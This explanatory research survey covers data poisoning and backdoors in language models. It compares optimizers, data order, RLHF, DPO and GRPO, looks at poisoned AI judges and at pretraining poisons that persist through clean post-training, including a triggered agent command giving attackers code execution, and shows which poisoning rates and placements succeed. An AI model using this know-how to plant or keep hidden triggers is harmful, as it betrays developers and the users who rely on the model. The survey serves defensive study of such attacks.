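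The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can matter even more. Both studies kept it fixed in their batch comparisons. In a separate test on Gemma-3-4B, Clarke and colleagues compared AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight, with plain gradient descent on mini-batches, which doesn't. The German backdoor reached 88% to 98% with AdamW but stayed at 0% with plain gradient descent at all three learning rates they tried. In the bird experiment, plain gradient descent taught Qwen3-8B some of the 19th-century style, but the style appeared about as often with the trigger (8.8%) as without it (10.1%). The runs with plain gradient descent may have trained too little. Even so, a failed attack under one optimizer is weak evidence that the data is harmless under another.

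### The order of the data

Developers usually shuffle their fine-tuning data, but some train on one dataset after another, which can put all the poisons together. Souly and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and their backdoor for harmful requests. They moved the poisons and matching refusals to the start or end of training and used the harmless examples for the rest.

Spreading the poisons throughout training worked best. At a constant learning rate, placing 100 or more poisons at the end worked about as well, while placing them at the start was mostly ineffective because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. With only 20 poisons, however, placing them at the start worked better than placing them at the end. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on harmless data first makes the backdoor harder to learn. In support of this, poisoning at the end required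 fewer poisons when the dataset had 1,000 examples than when it had 10,000.

When the learning rate fell steadily to zero during training, evenly spread poisons worked about as well as before, but poisons placed at the end failed. If 100 poisons and their 100 matching refusals are the last of 10,000 examples, they occupy the final 2% of training, where the learning rate averages only 1% of its starting value, so the updates are too small to teach the model much.

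## Poisoned preference data under different alignment methods

In preference training, an attacker poisons comparisons between answers rather than single answers. The lighthouse prankster could flip a label so that a rhyming answer beats the prose answer an honest annotator preferred, or add a new comparison in which a rhyming answer wins. The effect depends on whether the developer uses RLHF or DPO.

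### Two routes from a comparison to a model

In RLHF, the developer first trains a reward model to give a score $r(x, y)$ to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The language model then answers prompts itself, and the developer adjusts it to increase

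$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

For DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, the loss on one comparison is

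$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the frozen copy's probability for the same answer. Each logarithm measures how much more probable training has made that answer, so the loss falls when the preferred answer gains more than the rejected one. A low $\beta$ again lets the model move further from its starting point.

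*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal solution in theory. If one is easier to poison, the difference should come from how training works in practice.

In DPO, a flipped comparison acts on the language model directly. Let $m$ be the number inside $\sigma$ when a pair is correctly labelled. A correctly labelled pair pushes the model towards $y_w$ with strength $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and a flipped pair pushes it towards $y_l$ with strength $\beta\sigma(m)$. At the start $m = 0$, so both pushes are equally strong. Once the model clearly prefers $y_w$, another correctly labelled pair hardly moves it, but a flipped pair pushes with almost the full strength $\beta$.

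A flipped pair enters the reward model's loss in the same way, but the language model trains on its own answers rather than on the prankster's rhyme. The backdoor reaches the language model only if lighthouse questions come up during reinforcement learning, the model sometimes answers them in rhyme, and the reward model scores the rhyme above prose. Otherwise, the poison affects only the reward model.

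### The reward model as a filter

Rando and Tramèr (2023) provided the first detailed evidence in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They took about 42,500 comparisons in which annotators had chosen the less harmful answer. In a random share of these, they added a trigger to the prompt and flipped the label. The table gives the share of triggered test pairs on which the reward model still scored the safer answer higher.

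| Comparisons flipped | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Rando and Tramèr found that flipping about 210 comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model, while its accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%. But the final language model acquired a general backdoor for harmful requests only when they flipped 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100. This was true for both sizes of language model, although they used 7-billion-parameter reward models for both.

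The tenfold gap between poisoning rates of 0.5% and 5% somewhat overstates how much reinforcement learning filters out the poison. A 7B reward model that had completely reversed its judgement would score about 27%, since it is normally right only 73% of the time. An accuracy of 42.5% is closer to indifference than reversal, so the reward model does little to push the language model towards harmful responses. At a 4% poisoning rate, though, the reversal was nearly complete and the attack still failed on the final model. Rando and Tramèr found that the difference in reward scores, which accuracy doesn't measure, kept growing with the poisoning rate. A higher rate also put more triggered prompts into reinforcement learning, because they used the same prompts in both stages. A developer who used fresh prompts for reinforcement learning might never expose the model to the trigger.

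The 5% threshold also depended on the recipe and the target. Flipping 3% was enough when PPO made two passes through the prompts instead of one, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough when all the poisons concerned one harmful topic, but then the backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted new comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. The preferred answers mentioned a company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably, without a trigger. The planted comparisons made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of the other. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model and an 11-billion-parameter language model, both from Google's FLAN-T5 series. Instead of PPO, they used a simpler method called best-of-N, in which the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language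 model trains on the answers picked. An attack counted as successful if the intended mentions became more frequent over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. After three rounds, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded.

When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's answers, it picked few of the planted mentions until most of the answers contained one. With a poisoned reward model, every attack succeeded if the language model already produced the planted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers after SFT. If the rate is the same for every prompt, the chance that at least one of 32 answers contains the mention is about 82% at a rate of 5.3%, but only 3% at a rate of 0.1%, so at the lower rate the reward model rarely has one to choose. The poisoned answers were also in the SFT data, which helped the attacker reach a high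 enough rate. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest taking SFT data and reward-model data from different sources.

### How much poison DPO needs

DPO has no such filter. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reported that poisoning only 0.5% of the data was enough to compromise DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO. They used the same preference data as Rando and Tramèr and fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters with LoRA.

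The 0.5% applies only to pairs that the attacker selected, so the comparison is less unfavorable to DPO than it sounds. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean copy of the victim model, then flipped the pairs on which it had the clearest preference, because these have the largest effect on training once flipped. The table shows how much more harmful the trigger made each model's answers after five passes through the data, as scored by a clean reward model whose scores have no fixed range.

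| Victim | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 4% random | 4% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 3.01 | 6.22 |
| Gemma-7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.25 | 5.98 |

When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, DPO needed 4% to 5% of the data to be poisoned, much like PPO, and a direct comparison of the two methods at 10% also gave similar results. The difference between the methods came from selecting which pairs to poison, which seems to help an attacker less with PPO. Rando and Tramèr found that flipping the most clearly harmful pairs corrupted the reward model about as well as flipping random ones.

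An attacker who doesn't know the victim model would have to select the pairs on a surrogate. The 0.5% of pairs that scored highest on Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, compared with about 0.5% for two random selections of that size. Llama 2's selection had almost no overlap with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not train one model on the pairs selected for another, so the overlap is only indirect evidence about transfer. For an attacker with no access to the victim, the safer estimate from this study is 4% to 5%.

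Even that estimate depends on the model family and the fine-tuning recipe. After two training passes with 4% of the pairs flipped at random, the trigger raised the score by 4.72 on Gemma but only 0.41 on Llama 2. A lower $\beta$ made Llama 2 easier to poison. Without a trigger, an attacker had to flip about 25% of the pairs, even when choosing which ones to flip, presumably because the unflipped pairs directly contradicted the flipped ones.

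A model trained with DPO can also learn to rank the attacker's answers higher without reliably generating them. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained on 10% poisoned pairs learned to rank the planted answers above the rejected ones, but the attack success rate on new prompts was lower than that ranking suggested. The DPO loss compares only the two answers in each pair, so a model can assign a rhyme a higher probability than the rejected prose answer and still assign some other prose answer a higher probability than both.

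### The same DPO poisons in 22 models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues ran DPO on 22 models from eight families, apparently with the same poisoned comparisons each time, which makes this fixed-data transfer. One attack poisoned 3% of the data so that a trigger would make the model mention one of four targets (two brands and two political subjects). The other poisoned 5% so that a trigger would make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty.

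For the first attack, the average rise in mentions over a clean-trained control ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Closely related models could also differ widely. The trigger raised mentions of immigration by 64 points in Llama-3-8B but by less than one point in Llama-3.1-8B.

The choice of trigger partly explains these gaps. When Fu and colleagues repeated one brand attack with eight different triggers, the rise for Llama-3-8B ranged from 5 to 97 points. The main experiments used one of the weakest triggers for that model. A low score in the benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model resists poisoned preference data in general.

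They conclude that larger models are not reliably safer and that the effect of size varies between series. The results for the first attack support this, but those for the second follow a more regular pattern. The table compares the smallest and largest models they tested in each series.

| Series | Sizes | Rise in planted mentions | Fall in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B and 32B | 8.0 and 54.0 | 16.3 and 33.5 |
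| Qwen-1.5 | 4B and 14B | 36.8 and 81.9 | 24.5 and 28.7 |
| Llama-2 | 7B and 13B | 66.9 and 12.0 | 20.2 and 24.0 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B and 9B | 10.6 and 8.9 | 20.1 and 24.9 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 9.7 and 15.0 | 13.1 and 17.3 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B and 9B | 2.3 and 0.7 | 24.1 and 26.9 |

Answer quality fell further in the larger model in all six series. As with Bowen and colleagues' scores, this may be because larger models start with better answers and so can drop further, rather than because they learn the backdoor more readily.

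Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate $r$ between 0.01% and 5% and found a log-linear relation with the frequency $f$ of planted mentions. For one brand in Llama-3-8B, the fit was

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

They take this to mean that even a little poison can change a model dramatically, but the formula suggests that nearly all the effect comes at the top of the range of poisoning rates. If the logarithm is natural, $f$ is 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%, so each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. The fit is also unreliable for some models. For the same brand in Qwen-1.5-14B, it gives about 6% at a rate of 3%, but the main results show a rise of 65 points.

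Finally, they tried the second attack with four alternatives to DPO, but only on Llama-2-7B. Quality fell by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and by 27.6 to 28.6 points with three of the alternatives, including rDPO, which was designed to tolerate wrong labels. Only IPO, a variant that limits overfitting, had a noticeably smaller fall, at 22.7 points, but it also changed the model's answers without the trigger more than the others did.

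### DPO and PPO side by side

No published study seems to have tested one fixed set of poisoned comparisons with several alignment methods on several model families. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used the same collection of comparisons and the same kind of flip for DPO and for a reward model with PPO, on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. However, the flipped pairs were chosen at random and the two methods had different poisoning rates, so the poisoned sets were similar but not identical. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) matched the data and poisoning rates for DPO and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, but used only one base model.

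DPO was much easier to poison. On Qwen3 1.7B, flipping 1.5% of the comparisons gave an attack success rate of 92.8% on harmful requests, and flipping 2% gave 100%. Flipping 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own. When the SFT data was poisoned too, the attack worked on the three larger models but still failed on Qwen3 1.7B.

The results for Llama-3 8B support the same conclusion. In one experiment, Sanderson and colleagues gave the SFT poisons a different trigger, which isolates the effect of the preference data. Flipping 1% of the DPO pairs lowered the average safety score of triggered answers to −5.23, compared with 1.14 for answers without a trigger. Flipping 3% of the reward model's pairs made almost no difference.

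A small amount of SFT poison also helped the DPO attack. Poisoning 0.5% of the SFT refusals and 1% of the comparisons gave an ASR of 100% on Qwen3 1.7B. Sanderson and colleagues treat this as the same budget as 1.5% of the comparisons alone, but the two datasets differ in size. The 0.5% is about 22 of 4,500 refusals. If they used all 42,500 or so comparisons, the split attack needed about 450 poisons and the DPO-only attack about 640, so the percentages understate the split attack's advantage.

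These results seem to conflict with those of Pathmanathan and colleagues, who found DPO and PPO about equally robust to random flips, and of Rando and Tramèr, whose PPO attack worked at 5% poisoning. The SFT stage may explain part of this. Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned data in SFT for simplicity, so their main attack resembles the combined attack, though they state that it also works when the SFT data is clean. Sanderson and colleagues, however, first trained their models on thousands of refusals. If a model almost never complies with harmful requests, there are almost no compliant responses for a corrupted reward model to reinforce. To test this, researchers could measure how often each model complies with triggered requests just before reinforcement learning begins.

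### Rewards from programs and AI judges

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with positive weights more probable and the others less so. The rewards often come from a program that checks a maths answer or runs code. Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO is robust to preference poisoning by construction in such cases, because nobody supplies preference labels.

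That is true of flipped labels, but outsiders may still supply the prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted 200 prompts, about 2% of the training set, without changing the checking program. Each prompt combined an ordinary task with a harmful request so that the model tended to earn the reward only when it complied. They selected the prompts using Llama 3 models as surrogates, then trained five models from three families. The table gives the ASR for the maths task, with the trigger present in both columns.

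| Victim | After clean training | After training with 200 poisons | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 65.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 60.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 51.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 53.1 points |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 47.5 points |

This is some of the best evidence of transfer for any kind of preference or reward training, since it has clean-trained controls and the poisons appear to be the same for every victim. The rise was slightly larger in the surrogates' own family than in the others. Poisons for science and coding tasks gave similar results. The effect seems to depend little on the rest of the data, as training on the 200 poisons alone gave an ASR within four points of these figures on every model.

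Researchers also disagree about how well training tolerates accidental errors in the checked answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some earlier evidence of robustness came from labels that were assumed to be wrong but were often right, while *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic about robustness. This disagreement has little bearing on backdoors, because accidental errors mostly make a model worse at maths, whereas poisons reward the same behaviour every time the trigger appears.

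When no program can check the answers, developers often use another language model as a judge. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge can pass a trait to a neutral student through its choices between answers, each of which carries one bit of information, but did not test transfer across architectures. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, have since run such tests with GRPO, where the student receives only the judge's scores for its own answers. A hidden preference still reached the student, but they detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. Similarly, number lists carry a preference well only between copies of one model.

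A judge with an open bias could be a more serious problem across families. In *BadJudge* (2025), poisoning 1% of the training data for a judge that compares pairs of answers gave an ASR of 98.8%. If such a judge openly favoured rhymes about lighthouses, a student from any family could learn to write them, provided it already produced one sometimes.

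## Pretraining poisons after clean post-training

An attacker who can only post text on the web can poison a model's pretraining data, but not the developer's fine-tuning examples, preference labels or reward prompts. After pretraining, the developer turns the base model into a product through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, using clean data the attacker has never seen. The poison's effect has to last through all of this post-training.

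Some planted behaviours survive clean post-training almost undiminished, and others disappear. A behaviour can also be nearly undetectable in the base model and emerge only during post-training.

### Four attacks on models trained from scratch

Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether pretraining poisons survive clean post-training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, based on the open OLMo series. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisons serving one of four aims. They then applied SFT and DPO on clean helpfulness and safety data. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after this training, compared with unpoisoned models.

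| Aim | Needs a trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (the model writes gibberish) | Yes | Persisted, with gibberish in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Context extraction (it repeats its prompt, which may be private) | Yes | Persisted, and grew stronger with model size |
| Belief manipulation (it favours a product or a false fact) | No | Persisted, as a consistent bias on new questions |
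| Jailbreaking (it complies with harmful requests) | Yes | No measurable effect |

For context extraction, Zhang and colleagues compared the triggered models with a demanding baseline, clean models attacked with a hand-written prompt designed to extract the same text. The backdoor extracted slightly less than this prompt in the smallest model and more in the larger ones. The other three attacks showed no clear pattern with model size.

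They also tested denial of service at lower poisoning rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and the lowest rate at which it clearly persisted was 0.001%, or 1 million of the 100 billion tokens. The next rate down was 100,000 tokens. Between these two amounts are the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that were enough for a similar backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models.

The failure of jailbreaking is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor, whereas backdoors planted by fine-tuning in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) survived such training. But the models may never have learned the backdoor properly. They were trained on only about 5% of the full OLMo dataset, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained original. The poisoned models often became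 incoherent when the trigger was present, so it still had some effect, though not one that a safety classifier would detect.

Souly and colleagues point out that a base model normally continues a harmful request with harmful text, so tests can't distinguish a jailbreak backdoor from ordinary behaviour until the model has learned to refuse.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) replicated the denial-of-service and context-extraction backdoors in a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 210 billion tokens. The same training run included nine other experiments. With the trigger, the model leaked a significantly larger share of its prompts. This supports the claim that such backdoors can be planted during pretraining, but it doesn't add evidence that they persist through post-training, because the measurements were made on the pretrained model.

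### A backdoor that appears during clean training

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues extended the test to agents that issue terminal commands. They pretrained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The planted behaviour was to issue a fixed command that would let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

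Post-training used only clean data. It began with SFT on about 144,000 examples. Roughly half were terminal tasks, most of the rest were general instructions, and some were safety data. DPO on safety preferences followed, then reinforcement learning with GRPO on terminal tasks that a program could check.

The researchers used two triggers: a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, and a class of ordinary-looking file paths that might occur in a user's own request. They tested each model on about 1,000 new prompts, with 32 attempts at each. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one attempt produced the command, averaged over three training runs. The final column gives the success rate for single attempts.

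| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | After GRPO, single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, file path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7B, file path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4B, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6B, rare string | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B, rare string | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
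| 4B, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model is the clearest example of how clean training can make a backdoor more effective. After pretraining, the file-path trigger worked on 2.9% of prompts. After SFT on data with no poisons, it worked on 55.9%. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. SFT taught it that format, which allowed it to act on an association it had already learned. A developer who relied on the same test of the base model would have been wrongly reassured by the low rate.

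The 4-billion-parameter model's average of 30.2% after pretraining is misleading because one of its three runs reached 85.0%, while the other two were at about 1% and 4%. Clean SFT didn't always strengthen the backdoor. All three runs of the smallest model scored at least 3.0% with the file-path trigger after pretraining, but one fell to 0.2% after SFT.

For an agent with many users, it is reasonable to count an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts, because the attacker may need only one success. In the largest agent, the rare string worked in 1.8% of single attempts, and it worked at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, the second figure would have been roughly 40%, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts.

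The file-path trigger worked about as well with paths that were not in the poisons. After SFT, the largest model scored 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisons. The poison did not noticeably reduce the models' performance on ordinary tasks, so standard capability tests would not have revealed it.

How the poisons were written mattered more than any stage of clean training. The table gives results for the stronger of two kinds of poisoned document. With the weaker kind, at the same poisoning rate, the file-path trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest agent, and the rare string worked on almost none. If one set of poisons fails, that is therefore little evidence that a post-training pipeline removes backdoors.

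### What happens at lower poisoning rates

Hu and colleagues report in their abstract that the 4-billion-parameter model reaches roughly 92% and that the attack still works at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. These results come from different triggers. The tests at lower rates on the full 100-billion-token corpus used the rare string, with one training run per rate.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempts |
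|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The run at 0.1% was the strongest of the three in the main experiment, so the drop looks somewhat steeper than it would from the average. At the lowest rate, the trigger worked on about 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%). The models at the two lower rates never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so these few successes are probably a real effect of the poison, though the higher score at the lower rate is probably noise.

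The largest model had only one low-rate test of the file-path trigger, with 250 poisoned documents, and the model never issued the command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model issued the command 0.2% of the time after SFT and never after GRPO. These results therefore don't show how much poison this more dangerous trigger needs.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 20.8% after training on a 40-billion-token corpus with 50,000 poisoned documents that used the rare string. This result is hard to fit to a simple rule about rate, count or model size. In the main experiment, the same size of model trained on about ten times as many poisons, at four times the rate, but its three runs averaged 4.0% and none exceeded 9.4%. The 4-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents in the larger corpus scored 0.8%. Shorter pretraining may have helped the backdoor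 persist, but the 20.8% result comes from a single run and could be an outlier.

### Whether larger models retain more

In the main experiment, the ASR after GRPO rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. For the file-path trigger, the rise from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters looks real, since the weakest 4-billion run reached 87.9% and the strongest 1.7-billion run reached 83.5%. The runs of the two smaller models overlapped.

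Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a preference between companies. Pretraining with a poisoning rate of 0.1% raised the preference about equally at every model size. After clean SFT, the rise was 7.4 points in the smallest model (65 million parameters) but 2.6 points in the largest (1.3 billion). The largest model kept none of the effect when the poisons were in plain text rather than a question-and-answer layout.

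The two studies cover different model sizes, and Hu and colleagues planted a triggered command while Graf and colleagues planted a general preference. Graf and colleagues could measure the preference in the base model, so they know how much of it SFT removed. Hu and colleagues could not see most of the backdoor until after SFT, so a higher final score in a larger model could mean that it learned more during pretraining, forgot less afterwards, or became better at using the chat format. It is too early to extend either trend to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

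### Decay under continued clean pretraining

A backdoor may also fade before post-training begins, if the poisons appear early in pretraining and the developer continues on clean text. To study this, Souly and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on three mixtures of clean data and poisons for their language-switching backdoor. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued on clean text for at least 1,700 updates.

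The ASR fell slowly, but at different speeds for the three mixtures, which differed in how many poisons each poisoned batch contained and how often such batches occurred. One backdoor initially weakened faster than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 clean updates. Neither the ASR straight after poisoning nor its early rate of decay is therefore enough to predict how long a backdoor will last. Having tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which way of spreading poisons produces the most durable backdoor.

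In a second test, they trained the model on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then finished the original run on about 1,000 batches of clean text. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates. With a logarithmic decline, if the ASR falls by 5 points between updates 250 and 500, the next 5-point drop takes another 500 updates and the one after that takes 1,000. Most of the drop comes early, and a weakened backdoor can persist for a long time.

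At first, the backdoor also responded to some strings that resembled the trigger. The developer's clean training quickly removed these false activations, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly. For a time, this training therefore made the backdoor more precise and harder to discover by accident.

These tests cover 1,700 updates, about 1.2% of the 143,000 in Pythia's full pretraining. A poison that appears only in the first half of pretraining would be followed by tens of thousands of clean updates. Poisons scattered at random, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, keep appearing until the end of pretraining, which leaves little time for this kind of decay.

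### Why clean training removes some behaviours

Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training on Pythia by fine-tuning the poisoned model on 2,000 examples that taught it to answer in English even when the question was in German. The ASR of the language-switching backdoor fell almost to zero, whether or not they first fine-tuned the model on the Alpaca instructions.

One possible explanation for the mixed results is that clean training removes a planted behaviour mainly when it has to suppress the same behaviour elsewhere. Let $p$ be the probability that a model already assigns to the correct next token in a clean example. Training pushes up that token's score with a strength of

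$$1 - p$$

Training on an example hardly changes a model that already gives the target answer a probability $p$ close to 1. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes a model rhyme when a prompt contains a made-up word. If the model otherwise answers in prose, training it on clean prose answers to prompts without that word changes it little. But if the model often rhymes without the word and the developer trains it to stop, the updates have to suppress rhyming in general, which may also remove the backdoor.

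The simulated safety training fits this account, because a model that normally answers German questions in German has to change a lot to answer them in English. The failed jailbreak fits too, because safety training has to suppress a base model's general tendency to comply. By contrast, a model doesn't write gibberish or issue the attacker's command unless the trigger is present, so training on clean examples has little to correct.

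Results for DPO also suggest that clean post-training weakens a poison more when it targets the planted behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor for harmful requests during SFT, with an ASR above 90%. After clean DPO on safety comparisons, Qwen3 1.7B gave similarly safe answers with and without the trigger. Hu and colleagues also used safety comparisons for DPO, but their planted command had nothing to do with ordinary refusals, and its ASR barely changed. However, the two backdoors were introduced at different stages, which may also help explain the difference. Graf and colleagues' results fit this account less well, because their planted preference faded even though the SFT data wasn't designed to correct it.

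Post-training can leave other traces of earlier training largely intact. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured signs that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had trained on particular documents, each seen once. The average signal was 70% of its earlier strength after SFT, 90% after DPO, and 89% after two stages of reinforcement learning. The set of documents with the strongest signals changed considerably during post-training. Retaining a trace of a document is much less than retaining a working backdoor, but the result is further evidence against assuming that several stages of clean training erase the effects of earlier training.

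### How the tested pipelines compare with a full one

Commercial developers rarely publish their full recipes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open series of models and gives an idea of what a current pipeline contains.

| Study or model | Models | Clean training after the poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion parameters | SFT and DPO |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | SFT, DPO and GRPO |
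| Souly and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion | More pretraining or, separately, SFT against the planted behaviour |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | SFT |
| *Apertus 1.5*, for comparison (no poisoning test) | 8 and 70 billion | SFT with a long-context stage, reinforcement learning, DPO and alignment to a charter |

Hu and colleagues' pipeline comes closest, but its later stages were small. DPO used 9,369 comparisons and ran for about 220 updates, which took less than half an hour. GRPO used 200 single-turn training tasks. DPO hardly changed the ASR, but it was so brief that this is only modest evidence about what happens when a developer uses preference training to change a model's behaviour substantially. In *Apertus 1.5*, for example, DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on one chat benchmark by 33.5 points.

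None of the poisoning studies included midtraining, a phase between pretraining and SFT in which many developers give more weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues note that its effect on a poison is unknown. Midtraining on clean data might slowly weaken the backdoor, as continued pretraining did in Souly and colleagues' study, but it could strengthen the backdoor if the poisoned documents are among those given extra weight.

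The studies that measured persistence put poisons directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker's text first has to be collected and pass the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of planted comments would be collected and pass the filters, even on pages that accept comments. The poisoning rates in the persistence studies are rates after filtering, so an attacker would have to publish much more text to reach them.

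Hu and colleagues' poisons made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 100 million tokens. The same amount would be only 0.0025% of a four-trillion-token corpus. Nobody has shown whether the command backdoor would depend on the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the corpus at that scale.

None of these studies took one poisoned base model through several complete post-training pipelines, which would be the most relevant experiment for an attacker who doesn't know the recipe. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs to help answer such questions, and some have since done this. *Apertus* (2025) describes 50 harmless conversations that its developers included twice in the pretraining data, and nowhere else, to study whether the behaviour persists through realistic post-training. That is a small dose, so a negative result would be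 weak evidence about larger ones. The *Gaperon* models contain a harmless language-switching backdoor, have up to 24 billion parameters, and were trained on two to four trillion tokens. Their checkpoints are public, so other researchers can apply different post-training recipes to the same poisoned base model without paying for the pretraining.

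## Backdoored models after further fine-tuning by someone else

A backdoor can spread without the data that created it. The lighthouse prankster could fine-tune a Llama model on the rhyming answers and publish the weights. Other people would then download the model and fine-tune it for their own purposes without ever having seen the prankster's data. Some of their recipes would remove the rhymes, and others would not.

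*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) tested whether backdoors survive further fine-tuning in BERT, an early Google language model that developers fine-tuned to classify texts. The researchers trained BERT on poisoned examples so that a rare word would produce the attacker's label, then fine-tuned it on clean data. After fine-tuning on clean movie reviews, the word still turned every negative verdict positive. When they used smaller batches and a learning rate 2.5 times higher, the word turned only 39.5% of negative verdicts positive, compared with 6.3% in a model that had never been poisoned. The new settings lowered the unpoisoned model's accuracy by about two points.

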